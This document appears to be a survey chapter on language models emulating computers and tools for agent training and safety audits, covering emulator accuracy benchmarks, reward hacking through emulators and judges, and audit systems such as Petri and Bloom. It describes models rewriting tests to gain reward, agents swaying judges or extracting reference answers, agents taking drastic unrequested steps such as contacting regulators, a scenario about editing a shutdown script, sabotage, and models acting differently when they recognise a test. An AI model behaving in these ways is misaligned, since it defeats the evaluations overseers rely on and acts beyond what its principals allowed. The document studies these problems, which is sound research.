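An emulator working from the history also differs from the grid game because it responds to how the session reached its current state, as well as to the state itself. Everitt and colleagues note that the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and the action. With an emulator, two agents might create identical files, one with a single command and the other after several errors, and then get different results from the same next command. Treating the whole history as the state would restore the assumption, but almost every state would then occur only once, and a designer who knew the rule for one would learn little about the others.

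| | Small grid game | Container | Emulated shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| What produces the result | A few written rules | The operating system and other programs | A language model's prediction |
| What the agent can send | A short list of moves | Any text | Any text |
| Effects outside the session | None | None if the isolation holds and the network is off | None if the four premises hold |
| Where the state is | Positions on the board | Files, memory and running programs | Prompt and history, sometimes a separate record |
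| Can a designer read the rules? | Yes, and list every result | Yes, as code, but not list every result | Only the prompt; the weights are numbers |
| Does the same action repeat the same result? | Yes, unless the rules include chance | Usually, if the clock and other outside inputs are the same | Only with the same model, prompt, history and sampler state, on deterministic serving software |
| Where unintended reward can come from | A faulty reward or a bug in the rules | Also answer files, editable tests and the grader | A faulty reward, wrong or influenced responses, and the judge |

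### Reward without a machine to break

An emulated shell has no outside effects, which rules out some ways of cheating. For example, o3 could not have searched a scoring program's memory or copied from a grader's folder if neither had existed. But reward depends on what the scoring system receives, and an agent may be able to cheat by changing that without changing anything outside the session.

According to Everitt and colleagues, an agent can have a reason to influence something for the sake of reward only if that thing lies on a causal path from the agent's actions to the reward. In a container, one such path runs through the files to the checking program. An emulated shell has no such files, but another path remains. The agent's command affects the emulator's response, which enters the history that a judge reads to assign the reward. Exploitation is possible through such a path, but it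 may not happen.

Unlike an emulated computer, the one in *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) really ran the code. Wu and Tang deliberately let two small models edit the function that tested their solutions to programming problems. At first, the models replaced the tests with checks that their own programs failed when the computer ran them. The models went back to solving problems honestly for a while, earned little reward, and then replaced the tests with instructions that only printed a message. Wu and Tang note that restricting access to the tests would ordinarily be the simpler remedy.

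In an emulated shell, neither the program nor the tests run. A faulty program passes if the emulator predicts that it passes, so an agent might get it to pass without editing the tests, by adding a confident comment to its code that the bug is fixed. File permissions don't help much either, because there is no real operating system to enforce them and the emulator has to keep track of them along with everything else.

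A language model that scores the agent may not catch the emulator's error. Li and colleagues, who emulated the airline tools, also used a language model to assess, among other things, whether the agent had handled the tool responses correctly, but an agent can correctly handle a response that is false. *EnvSimBench* warns of a related problem in which the emulator shows the agent the right text but updates the state incorrectly, so nothing in the session reveals the error.

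Text can also influence the judge directly. The Qwen Team's emulator, for example, raised its score in training by praising its own output. Because the model being trained was the emulator and not an agent, this is evidence that text can sway judges, not that agents can deceive emulators.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes exploiting an evaluator's blind spots from exploiting the environment. The second category includes rewriting tests and interfering with the channels through which an evaluator observes the agent. An emulated computer has no real test files to rewrite, but the emulator becomes one of those channels.

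Even an environment with no outside effects and a complete list of rules can allow this kind of interference. In another version of Everitt and colleagues' grid, the agent sees only four squares at a time, and its reward is the number of diamonds visible in the goal area. Stepping on a special square adds a fake diamond to its view, like a picture taped to a camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and walking to the goal.

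The grid still has a true number of diamonds, which a better reward could count. An emulated shell that keeps its state only in the history has no equivalent fact to check. To decide whether the agent really fixed the program, the designer has to work out what a real machine would have done, and the session may not contain enough information to tell.

Comparing the agent's final answer with a fixed solution avoids some of this, because the emulator can't make a wrong answer pass. However, the emulator may have access to the solution. For emulated web searches, the Qwen Team's training prompts include the question, the reference answer and an instruction not to leak it. An agent that got the emulator to leak the answer could submit it without doing the research.

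## How accurately language models predict what a computer would do

Researchers test a model's accuracy by running the same command on a real system and comparing the results. They can compare the text the agent would see, the state the command leaves behind, or the outcome of a whole session. A model can do well on one comparison and badly on another.

### Text games and shell commands

The first systematic measurements used text games. *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 31 small games about science and common sense, in which program code determines the result of every move. GPT-4 received the complete state of a game, its rules and a player's action, and had to predict the next state. Across 2,954 test moves, it correctly predicted at most 59.9% of those that changed the game's state.

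Many of the errors involved knock-on effects. If a player turns on a tap, the direct effect is that the tap is on, and the knock-on effect is that water fills the cup in the sink. GPT-4 predicted up to 77.1% of direct changes but at most 49.7% of knock-on changes. It did well on simple on-off properties and badly on properties that required arithmetic or scientific knowledge, such as temperature. Computers have knock-on effects too, such as when a command fills the disk and makes an unrelated program fail several minutes later.

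Four of the researchers tried the same task on five games that were especially hard for GPT-4. They got 80% right, while GPT-4 got about half. The comparison is rough because they chose some moves that GPT-4 had got right and some it had got wrong.

In *ShIOEnv*, Ragsdale and Boppana (2025) tested how accurately models predict the results of real shell commands. They took 357 inputs from the logs of decoy computers, ran each one on a small virtual machine, and recorded its output and any changes to files or settings. Before comparing predictions with the real results, they replaced all numbers with markers, so an incorrect process number did not count as an error. GPT-4.1-mini, given a description of the machine, predicted the result exactly for 24.7% of the commands. A much smaller model that they had trained on 500,000 executed commands was right for 45.7%, and Cowrie, a decoy program with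 hand-written rules, for 16.5%. GPT-4.1-mini was a small model even in 2025, so these figures are better evidence of the value of training than of what a strong model can do.

### Accuracy when the state changes

*EnvSimBench* tested larger and newer models. Its 400 questions come from 167 small programs that imitate business software, such as a fund manager's records or a login service. Each question gives the model the correct current state and the tool's code. An ordinary program marks the answer correct only if the predicted response matches the real one character for character and the predicted changes, applied to the old state, produce exactly the real new state.

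The state should stay the same in 100 of the questions, because the call either fails or only reads something, and change in the other 300. The table shows the percentage of exact matches for each of the seven models. The last column shows the results for the 300 questions where the state should change, with the models' reasoning mode turned on.

| Model | Response, no change due | State, no change due | Response, change due | State, change due | State, change due, with reasoning |
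|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84 | 100 | 68.7 | 10.0 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 83 | 100 | 64.3 | 23.0 | 24.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71 | 100 | 75.7 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78 | 100 | 72.7 | 22.7 | 24.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66 | 99 | 12.0 | 17.3 | 19.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 68 | 99 | 21.3 | 22.7 | 22.3 |
| GLM-5 | 77 | 100 | 81.7 | 21.3 | 22.0 |

When nothing should change, state accuracy was between 97 and 100% in every group of questions. When something should change, it was between 10 and 23% when the models answered without reasoning. The first result is weak evidence of skill, because a program that always predicted "no change" would get all 100 of those questions right. That program would score 25% on the whole benchmark, compared with 32.5% to 42.3% for the seven models.

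Accuracy fell steeply as a call changed more things. In a larger follow-up test, with 100 questions for each number of changes from zero to twelve, state accuracy was 53 to 81% for one change, 22 to 39% for two, and 1 to 6% for five. Difficulty also depends on whether the changes are related. One call in the original test made ten changes by blocking ten consecutive days in a property's booking calendar, and six of the models got it right because all ten followed the same pattern. Five unrelated changes are much harder, since the model has to work out each one from the code.

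The models often left out records that a call creates as a side effect. When a user returns a piece of equipment, for example, the program updates four fields and also adds an entry to a log. Among wrong answers to questions that involved at least three changes and required a new item like this log entry, 68 to 79% omitted the item. Four models also gave the returned equipment the same plausible status, which appears nowhere in the code.

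Sometimes a model rejected a valid call. In one question, a wildlife database should have accepted three sightings dated more than eleven days apart. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected all three as duplicates recorded within one minute. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 rejected them for invalid latitudes, although the latitudes were valid. *GlobeBench* (2026), a newer benchmark for emulators, also highlights these invented violations, which block actions that the real environment would have accepted. GPT-5.2 similarly enforced a return deadline that wasn't part of its scenario, but it had only a description to work from, while the models in the wildlife question had the code.

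### Correct responses with wrong states

In another question, a login service checks a one-time code. If the code is right, the service reports success and changes five fields in its state. It records that the verification succeeded and when, updates the attempts, marks the code as used and updates the session. Six of the seven models predicted the response exactly, but none predicted the state. DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5 all failed to record that the verification had succeeded.

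An emulator that stored this state might report a successful login and then, a few turns later, refuse a request because the user wasn't verified. The first response would have given the agent no warning of the refusal, and the agent could easily conclude that it had done something wrong.

When models got the state wrong, they often still got the response exactly right. *EnvSimBench* reports how often this happened on questions with one to six changes. For DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, between 58 and 100% of wrong states came with an exactly correct response at every number of changes, except that Gemini's figure was 23% at six. Some of these percentages are based on few cases, such as Gemini's 100%, which comes from eight wrong states.

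The table allows a check on more questions. When the state should have changed, GLM-5 got 81.7% of responses right but only 21.3% of states. It must have given a correct response but a wrong state on at least 60.4% of those questions, since it could have gotten both right on at most 21.3%.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M2.7, the figure was between 0 and 35%. *EnvSimBench* suggests that these two models may therefore be safer emulators, because their errors are easier to notice. That seems doubtful, because their responses mostly failed the check by giving only the message without the structure around it, often even when the state was right. Missing structure is therefore a poor sign of a wrong state. In ordinary use, there would also be no real response to compare with.

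These results apply most directly to emulators that keep a separate record of the state. An emulator that works only from the history doesn't list changes to the state, so it can't leave one out of the list. If the agent later checks whether the user is verified, the model can reread the history and may correctly infer that the successful login verified them, but it may also get this wrong.

### How strict the test is

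Exact matching understates how well the models would do in most uses. In the login question, Qwen3.5-397B identified all five fields and got four of them right. The fifth was the verification time, which the real program took from its clock, and the model's guess was about 34 seconds late. Qwen3.5-397B therefore failed the question, as did GPT-5.4, which had predicted no changes at all.

No model could have predicted what the clock would show. Unpredictable values like this appeared in 23 to 28% of the wrong answers to questions with three or more changes, so they account for only part of the problem. GPT-5.4 got 48 of those 250 questions right, or 19%. Counting every wrong answer that involved an unpredictable value as correct would raise its score to about 42%, which is generous because many of those answers also contained other mistakes.

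The choice of questions also affects the scores. Half of the original 400 involve three to six changes, whereas an agent in a terminal spends many of its turns listing folders and reading files. Only 20 questions test failed calls, and a few of the groups with many changes contain just four to six questions, where a single answer can move the group's score by 17 to 25 percentage points. The follow-up test is more reliable because it has 100 questions for each number of changes. Gemini's 81% for a single change has a 95% interval of 72 to 88%.

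The main results come from models answering without their reasoning mode, but turning it on did little to improve most models' accuracy on changed states, according to an appendix to *EnvSimBench*. DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 10% to 19%, and no other model gained more than 2.4 points on that measure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved far more on the wording of its responses, from 12% to 60.7%, perhaps because it stopped leaving out the wrapper. A small model trained specially for this task still reached only 45.3% across all 400 questions.

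### Marks from a judge

The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* uses a more forgiving method in its benchmark, AgentWorldBench. The team recorded five strong models acting as agents on tasks from nine existing tests, all on real systems. It took the first turn, the last turn and three in between from each session in the text-based domains, then kept a random half of all the samples, which left 2,170. For each sample, the emulator predicts the next observation from the real history, and a judge compares the prediction with the real output.

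The judge scores the same five qualities as during the emulator's training, including factual accuracy, and the benchmark converts the average to a scale from 0 to 100. The larger of the team's two trained emulators had the highest overall average, 58.71, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.25. Training improved the smaller emulator more, raising its average from 47.73 to 56.39.

Scores varied widely between kinds of environment. The best score was 59.18 for terminals, by Claude Opus 4.8, but only 37.82 for web search. Much of a terminal's output follows from earlier commands in the session, and the judge accepts any plausible value for details the emulator could not know. A search engine's results depend on what was on the web on the day of the search, and the judge gives a prediction no credit for factual accuracy if it contradicts the reference answer, even if it looks plausible.

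A score of 58.71 is an average mark, not the percentage of predictions that were right. A prediction with one wrong figure can earn most of the marks, though it would earn none under exact matching. The judge is also given only the text, so it can give full marks to a response that would leave the wrong state behind. The score also depends on which model is the judge. The Qwen Team tried three, which ranked the emulators in nearly the same order, but Gemini 3 Flash consistently gave higher scores than GPT-5.2. The team chose GPT-5.2 because it was the best at telling real outputs from predicted ones.

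Long and colleagues used the same kind of judging on three programs from EnvScaler, the collection that also supplied the programs for *EnvSimBench*. With only a prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 77 and 89 out of 100. The models in *EnvSimBench* got less than 25% of changed states right, even with reasoning turned on. The gap has several causes, because the questions and the models both differ, so these results don't show that emulators became several times more accurate.

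The Qwen Team also built a set of pass-or-fail checks, scored by the percentage passed. They include error checks, which test whether the emulator returns an error when a command should fail, and memory checks, which test whether its output reflects an earlier change, such as the new contents of a file. In terminal sessions, GPT-5.4 passed 88.7% of the error checks but only 53.7% of the memory checks, which resemble the shopping list that an agent writes, moves and then reads. The best model on those memory checks, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 56.1%. With ordinary tool calls, GPT-5.4 passed 88% of the memory checks. The team kept only cases in which the checks and the judge agreed, so the checks are not entirely independent of the judge.

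After training, the larger emulator's mark from the judge on search rose from 30.81 to 37.82, but its pass rate on the checks fell from 63.5% to 58.95%. The team had trained it mainly on a judge's marks, so it may have learned to write search results that look better to a judge without becoming more reliable.

### Newer models and whole sessions

In October 2026, Long and colleagues tested two newer models on the terminal part of AgentWorldBench, using the same judge. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.76 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 60.65 with only the standard prompt. GPT-5.4 had scored 53.69 and Claude Opus 4.8 59.18, so the newer models brought little improvement on their own.

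Changing the system around the model helped more. Trace2Env, which combines a stored state with a reference work compiled from old sessions, raised GPT-5.6 Sol's terminal score to 65.42. Without the reference work, the score was 60.06, so both parts seem to matter. Adding just the reference work to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's prompt gave 65.24, slightly better than the full system's 64.12. Across seven environments, the full system raised both models' averages by 6 to 7 points.

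All these scores measure single steps, each starting from a correct history. Long and colleagues also tested whole sessions in two text games. An agent first played each task in an emulated version of the game. The researchers then replayed the same commands in the real game to see whether they still worked.

| Game and emulator | Success when the agent plays the real game | Success inside the emulated game | Success when the emulated session's commands run in the real game |
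|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, prompt only | 93% | 97% | 3% |
| ALFWorld, Trace2Env | 93% | 88% | 85% |
| SciWorld, prompt only | 85% | 92.5% | 45% |
| SciWorld, Trace2Env | 85% | 87.5% | 60% |

In ALFWorld, the house game in which one emulator accepted the unsupported command "put", the agent succeeded in 97% of emulated tasks when the emulator had only a prompt. That rate was higher than in the real game, but almost none of the successes were genuine. With Trace2Env, the emulator rejected more invalid commands, so the agent succeeded less often, and most of its successes carried over to the real game.

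The 3% probably makes the first emulator look worse than it was. Most ALFWorld tasks require the player to place an object somewhere, so one mistake about the command for placing objects could spoil nearly every session. The agent also couldn't react during a replay. If it had been choosing its actions in the real game, it would have seen that "put" had no effect and might have tried "move". Still, the result shows that an agent's success rate inside an emulator can be almost useless for judging its plan.

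### How errors add up

A small chance of error at each step can become a large one over a session. A step is correct if the real system could have produced both the response and the resulting state, and the session diverges at the first incorrect step. Suppose that, if every step so far has been correct, the chance of an error on the next step is at most $e$, whatever command the agent sends.

The first step is then correct with probability at least $1-e$. If it is, the second step is also correct with probability at least $1-e$, so the chance that both are correct is at least $(1-e)^2$. Continuing in this way for $T$ steps gives a chance of at least $(1-e)^T$ that the session never diverges. Therefore

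$$P(\text{the session diverges within } T \text{ steps}) \le 1-(1-e)^T$$

If the error rate is at most 2% and a session has 40 steps, the limit is $1-0.98^{40}$, or about 55%. The next table gives the limit for other values.

| Highest error rate per step | 10 steps | 40 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 18% | 39% |
| 2% | 18% | 55% | 87% |
| 10% | 65% | 99% | over 99.9% |

To keep the chance of at least one error below 10% over 40 steps, an emulator would need an error rate of about 0.26% or less per step. None of the emulators above has an error rate close to that on commands that change several things at once.

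In a similar calculation in 2024, Wang and colleagues estimated that if GPT-4 got 59.9% of steps right, its chance of getting ten in a row right would be $0.599^{10}$, or less than 1%. Their estimate assumes that every step changes the state and that errors occur at a constant rate. The chance would usually be higher in a real session, because many steps only read something.

The bound holds whether or not errors are independent, but $e$ must cover every command the agent might send. A benchmark gives an average over the commands its designers chose. An emulator could have an average error rate of 2% on a benchmark and still be wrong half the time about an unusual command. If the agent used that command often, the session would diverge much sooner than one would expect from the average. Training could also make an agent use such commands more if the errors happened to bring it reward.

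The bound also counts every divergence equally, though many are harmless. A login time that is a few seconds too early to be possible, or a file size that is off by one byte, may never affect anything else. If the emulator leaves out a log entry that the agent never opens, the agent's task can continue exactly as it would have on a real machine. This helps explain how agents can learn useful skills from emulators that make frequent mistakes. Some invented details don't count as divergences at all. If an emulator makes up the contents of an unopened folder, it still describes a machine that could exist, as long as its later output is consistent with those contents.

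A divergence does harm when a later step or the reward depends on it. The missing verification field in the login service would not matter if the agent's task ended there. But if the next step were to change the user's password, the emulator could refuse a valid request because the field is missing, and the agent would lose its reward even though it acted correctly.

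## Testing the safety of agents with emulated tools

Developers run safety tests on emulated tools because they can't let an agent try the actions they most want to study, such as wiping a customer's records, on real systems. If an emulator wrongly refuses a password change during training, a careful agent loses some reward, but a similar mistake in a safety test could make a careful agent look dangerous or a careless one look safe.

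### A request to free disk space

Suppose a user tells an agent, "My disk is almost full, please free up some space," without saying which files matter. The agent has a shell on a laptop that a language model emulates. The developer has told the emulator that the disk holds a large browser cache and a folder called old_project, which contains the only copy of the user's research data.

The agent asks for the largest folders, and the emulator writes a listing that includes the cache and old_project. A careful agent clears the cache and asks about old_project, while a careless one deletes both and reports that it has freed 60 gigabytes. No real data is lost either way. Another language model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores how much harm the agent's actions would have done and whether the agent described them honestly. The judge can also read the developer's description, so it can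 take into account what was in old_project even if the agent never looked.

The developer can also tell the emulator to steer the session towards a hard case. For example, the emulator might make the cache so small that clearing it doesn't free enough space, which makes old_project the obvious next thing to delete. Few real laptops would be in exactly this situation, so a developer might need to run thousands of ordinary sessions to see it once. The emulator should only choose among things the laptop could plausibly contain. If it has already shown the agent a backup of old_project, it can't report after the deletion that no backup existed.

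Steering also changes what the score means. If the agent deletes the folder in 30 of 100 steered sessions, the result shows that it can make this mistake and often does when the situation is set up to elicit it, but not that 30% of real users would lose their data.

In 2023, Ruan and colleagues introduced ToolEmu, an early system for testing agents on emulated tools. In *ToolHazard*, Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026) cite it as an example of simulation by a language model. They write that this approach covers a wide range of environments, but that its feedback is partly random, which makes tests hard to reproduce. They instead have a language model write each environment as code before testing starts, and then run the code.

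### How a Petri audit works

Anthropic released Petri, short for Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions, in October 2025. Anthropic has since used it in assessing every new Claude model. One language model, called the auditor, emulates the tools and does several other jobs as well. An audit goes like this:

1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description in plain language of the scenario and the behaviour to look for.
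2. The auditor makes a plan, writes the agent's system prompt and invents some tools.
3. The auditor sends the agent a message as the user. When the agent calls a tool, the auditor writes the result.
4. If the session isn't leading anywhere, the auditor can roll it back to an earlier point and try something else. It can also write the opening words of the agent's next response.
5. A judge scores the transcript on scales such as deception, sycophancy and overall concern, and researchers read the worst cases.

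In the disk example, an agent that asked about old_project would have passed. With rollback, the auditor could return to the point before the agent asked and write a more tempting listing, and the agent would have no record of the first attempt.

For its first trial, Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models. It considers that number too small to explore many unusual cases, but finds single examples of bad behaviour informative whatever the average scores. In one group of tests, the agent had a routine job in a fictional organisation, such as summarising documents for a meeting, and the auditor had hidden evidence of wrongdoing among the files. Some agents tried to report it to outsiders without being asked. They did this far less when the system prompt gave them less freedom to act alone. GPT-5's average score for this behaviour fell from about 0.25 to under 0.05.

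Some agents tried to report the organisation even when the "wrongdoing" was explicitly harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic suggests that they may have been following familiar story patterns more than trying to prevent harm. The same could happen in any emulated test where an auditor plants a secret, because the secret sets up a story for the agent to complete. The agent might behave differently in a real office, where most odd documents turn out to be unimportant.

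Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and a filter for unrealistic output. Version 3 separated the software for the auditor from the software for the agent, so researchers can replace either one. Anthropic also handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools, to keep Petri independent of any AI company. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the documentation for the current version, lists over 170 built-in scenarios.

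### Measuring one behaviour with Bloom

Petri is designed to find problems, while its companion, *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), is designed to measure how common a known problem is. Bloom works in four stages. First, a language model studies a description of the behaviour, such as an agent resisting its own shutdown. Second, it invents many scenarios that might bring the behaviour out. Third, a model plays the user and writes the tool responses until the agent shows the behaviour or the session reaches its maximum length. Finally, a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of sessions that score at least 7.

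The true rate of a behaviour in an ordinary model is unknown, so Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom on models they had instructed to display ten different quirks, such as flattery. They hid the instructions from the judge. Bloom gave these models clearly higher scores than their ordinary versions on nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, and the transcripts showed that the ordinary model promoted itself just as much.

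Gupta and colleagues also scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 model judges. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed best, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean that it put the transcripts in the same order as the people did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came next at 0.75. Agreement was strongest for very low and very high scores, which is where it matters most for a threshold of 7. These figures probably overstate how well the two Claude models agree with people, because they had refined the judge's instructions by studying those models' mistakes. The sample is also small for 12 behaviours. Agreement also can't show that the transcripts resemble real use, since the people and the judge read the same emulated tool responses.

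The choice of emulator can noticeably affect the score. One quirk made a model increasingly cheerful as a conversation went on. When most models ran the sessions, the quirky version scored about six points higher than the ordinary one, but when GPT-5 ran them, the gap was about one point. In another test, which measured whether models favour themselves when judging, changing how much the evaluating model reasoned changed the ranking of several tested models, though Sonnet 4.5 remained the least biased. A Bloom score therefore depends on both the agent and the models that tested it, and Gupta and colleagues recommend always publishing the configuration alongside the score.

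### How an agent can tell

The main objection to all these tests is that an agent may notice that the computer isn't real and behave better than it otherwise would. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Anthropic, following work by Souly and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes clues in the task from clues in the environment. A task that suddenly gives an agent great power, secret information and a conflict of interest may make it suspect a test even on a real machine. Better emulation can remove only the environmental clues, such as a user who behaves oddly or tool responses that contradict each other.

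One way to measure whether an agent is aware of being tested is to count how often it mentions a test without being asked. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Kirk and colleagues, in which some models did this in 17 to 21% of audits. The count misses agents that notice the test but don't mention it.

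Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, used a comparison instead. A judge receives an audit transcript $E$ and a transcript of real use $D_i$, and has to pick the real one. With $N$ real transcripts, the realism win rate is

$$W = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{the judge picks } E \text{ over } D_i]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the audit fools the judge and 0 if it doesn't. A judge that could only guess would give a win rate of 50%. For standard Petri audits of coding agents, Kissane and colleagues measured 4.6%, so the judge found the fake about 95% of the time.

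A low win rate shows that a model can tell the two transcripts apart when asked to compare them. In an ordinary session, the agent has no second transcript and no reason to look for one. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore treat stated suspicion as a lower limit on awareness and the win rate as something closer to an upper limit, which leaves a wide range between 20% and 95%.

Kissane and colleagues also examined the judge's reasons for identifying audits in one scenario. The judge often called them "too clean", and a language model asked to invent a software project does tend to leave out the abandoned files and half-finished changes found in a real one. The judge also pointed to unrealistic users, artificial pressure and inconsistent tool results.

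Sonnet 4.5 also sometimes confidently labelled real coding sessions as tests. When it compared pairs of real transcripts, it tended to judge the ones with harmful requests less realistic. So its success at spotting audits may come partly from assuming that dangerous situations are tests. An agent that assumed this in real use could mistake an emergency for a test. To look for signs of this, Kissane and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 harmful first messages from real users. Each model mentioned a test in about 1% of its responses.

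### Attempts to raise realism

The filter in Petri 2.0 checks each of the auditor's messages and tool results before the agent sees them, and sends back for rewriting any that seem implausible. Anthropic also added concrete names and background to the seed instructions so that the auditor had less to invent. Together, the two changes cut the rate at which Claude models said they were aware of being tested by a median of 47.3%, compared with 37.2% for the filter alone. These are relative reductions, so with both changes a rate of 20% would fall to about 10.5%.

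Petri approves the auditor's output if the filter's model refuses to answer or returns a malformed response, according to Meridian Labs' version history. This keeps a long audit from crashing. But a model is probably most likely to refuse when a scenario contains harmful material, so the filter may be weakest on some of the scenarios that matter most.

Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor real material to copy, including system prompts, tool definitions and whole code projects. The win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The judge cited excessive cleanliness much less often, but inconsistent tool results slightly more often. A real project has more files and more connections between them for the auditor to keep track of.

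The same real prompts and projects barely helped when the task itself was suspicious. In one scenario, the agent learned that a newer model would replace it and found that it could edit the shutdown script. With real prompts and projects alone, the win rate stayed near zero. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding the real prompts and projects raised it only to 19.3%.

Ahlqvist and colleagues used extra computation on each step. In their method, critique refinement, the auditor drafts a tool result, and a copy of the model under test explains what makes it look artificial. The auditor revises the draft, and the copy picks the version that looks more like real use. In the main experiments, four drafts each went through two rounds of this, and the winning versions were then compared with each other to select one.

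| Agent under test | Win rate, standard Petri | Win rate, critique refinement | Concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |

These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Kissane and colleagues, because each agent judged its own audits and the real transcripts were different. In another version of the experiment, the win rate rose from 66% to 83% for the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 3% to 11% for the much stronger Opus 4.7. The small model couldn't reliably tell the audits from real use, so emulation may be good enough for testing weak models but not for the strongest ones.

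The second technique, Meridian Labs' *Dish*, runs the agent inside software used in real deployments, such as Claude Code, which supplies the real system prompt and tool definitions. The auditor still writes the tool results. Dish raised Sonnet 4.6's win rate on coding scenarios from 9% to 21%, with much smaller gains for the other four models. It didn't reduce spoken awareness. With critique refinement, GPT-5.5's win rate reached 9%, compared with 0.1% for standard Petri.

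To remove the suspicious task, Ahlqvist and colleagues then took the opening message from each of 50 real coding sessions, had the auditor emulate the rest, and compared the result with the original. Neither technique alone reached a 20% win rate for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8. Since the tasks were real and mostly mundane, the emulated environment and user must have made most of these audits recognizable. The experiment doesn't separate their effects, because the auditor writes both the user's messages and the tool results.

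*Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes a generator whose user messages were hard to tell from real ones. Giving it to a Petri auditor did not make long audits more realistic, which suggests that improving one message at a time isn't enough.

Some researchers avoid the problem by starting from real sessions. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) starts its audit from a public recording of ordinary coding work. In a similar method called LURE, researchers replay a real session and add one new request at the end. Researchers who only need the agent's next response don't need an emulator, but they learn what the agent would try to do, not how it would react to the result.

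### Whether realism changes behaviour

More realistic audits don't always produce worse behaviour. Kissane and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a bug to fix, a test that no honest fix could pass, and an instruction not to change the tests. Its cheating rate did not change significantly as the audits became more realistic. They caution that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that it is or isn't being tested, and the judge still usually spotted the audit, which had a win rate of 32.8%.

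Ahlqvist and colleagues found that concerning behaviour rose for three agents and fell for GPT-5.5. The transcripts suggest that the rises occurred because critique refinement had changed the scenarios, rather than because the agents were becoming less cautious. In standard audits of Sonnet 4.6, the harmful request tended to be explicit, and the agent refused. The realistic audits placed the harm inside routine work or built up to it gradually, and Sonnet 4.6 more often complied, in many cases after noting the problem in its reasoning.

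GPT-5.5's score had come largely from drastic steps that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. It took them when it had documents proving wrongdoing, had been bluntly ordered to stand down and could not reach a human. The realistic audits never combined these three conditions, and in them GPT-5.5 raised its concerns inside the organisation instead. The old audits may have exaggerated the risk, and the new ones may no longer test for it, since the three conditions may occur together in real use, but rarely.

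The same ambiguity affects Gram, a similar auditing system for Google's Gemini agents. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite Gram tests in which measured sabotage fell to near zero when the environments were more realistic and contained fewer nudges to misbehave. Because both changed at once, it is unclear how much of the earlier sabotage came from unrealistic tools.

Anthropic noticed that several models took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative after Petri 2.0 made the test scenarios more realistic. The new scenarios placed the opportunity for misbehaviour later in the session and among mundane material, and some agents didn't find it. An agent that never opens an incriminating file, for example, gets a good score even though it never had to decide how to act on what the file contains.

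Making a test more realistic can also make it less suited to its purpose. With critique refinement, audits followed their seed instructions less closely. The drop was largest for GPT-5.5, from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.5 was also the critic in its own audits, and its advice took the goal of the test into account in about 9% of cases, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. Letting a model help revise its own test also gives it a chance to collude, although Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of that. They checked the judge of spoken awareness against 65 human-labelled transcripts, but did not check the judges that scored realism, concerning behaviour and adherence.

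### The system cards of 2026

Some safety tests already had a serious problem in 2025 because models could recognise them. Willison (2025) quotes the system card, a report on testing published with the model, for Claude Haiku 4.5. In it, Anthropic declined to publish full results for scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. The model had often remarked that it was being tested, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour to represent what it would do in reality.

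Anthropic still uses audit scores to compare models. Its card for Claude Opus 5 calls that model the company's most aligned to date on the automated audit, and in September 2026 Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as a slight regression. Over the same period, models have become more aware of being tested. According to the Claude Sonnet 5 card, the model mentioned tests significantly more than earlier models did, and its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. The card describes the effects on behaviour so far as modest.

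The newest figures on how often awareness of a test is linked to a model's choices come from the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. As Cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, an investigating model uses tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge scores each audit transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings link awareness of a test to something the model chose to do. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

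The 43% doesn't measure how often the model recognised a test, because it leaves out cases where the model noticed a test and acted no differently. It also doesn't measure how often misbehaviour was hidden, since awareness may have influenced a choice that was harmless either way. Cheema complains that the card doesn't give the direction or size of the effect, so readers can't tell how far to adjust the audit scores.

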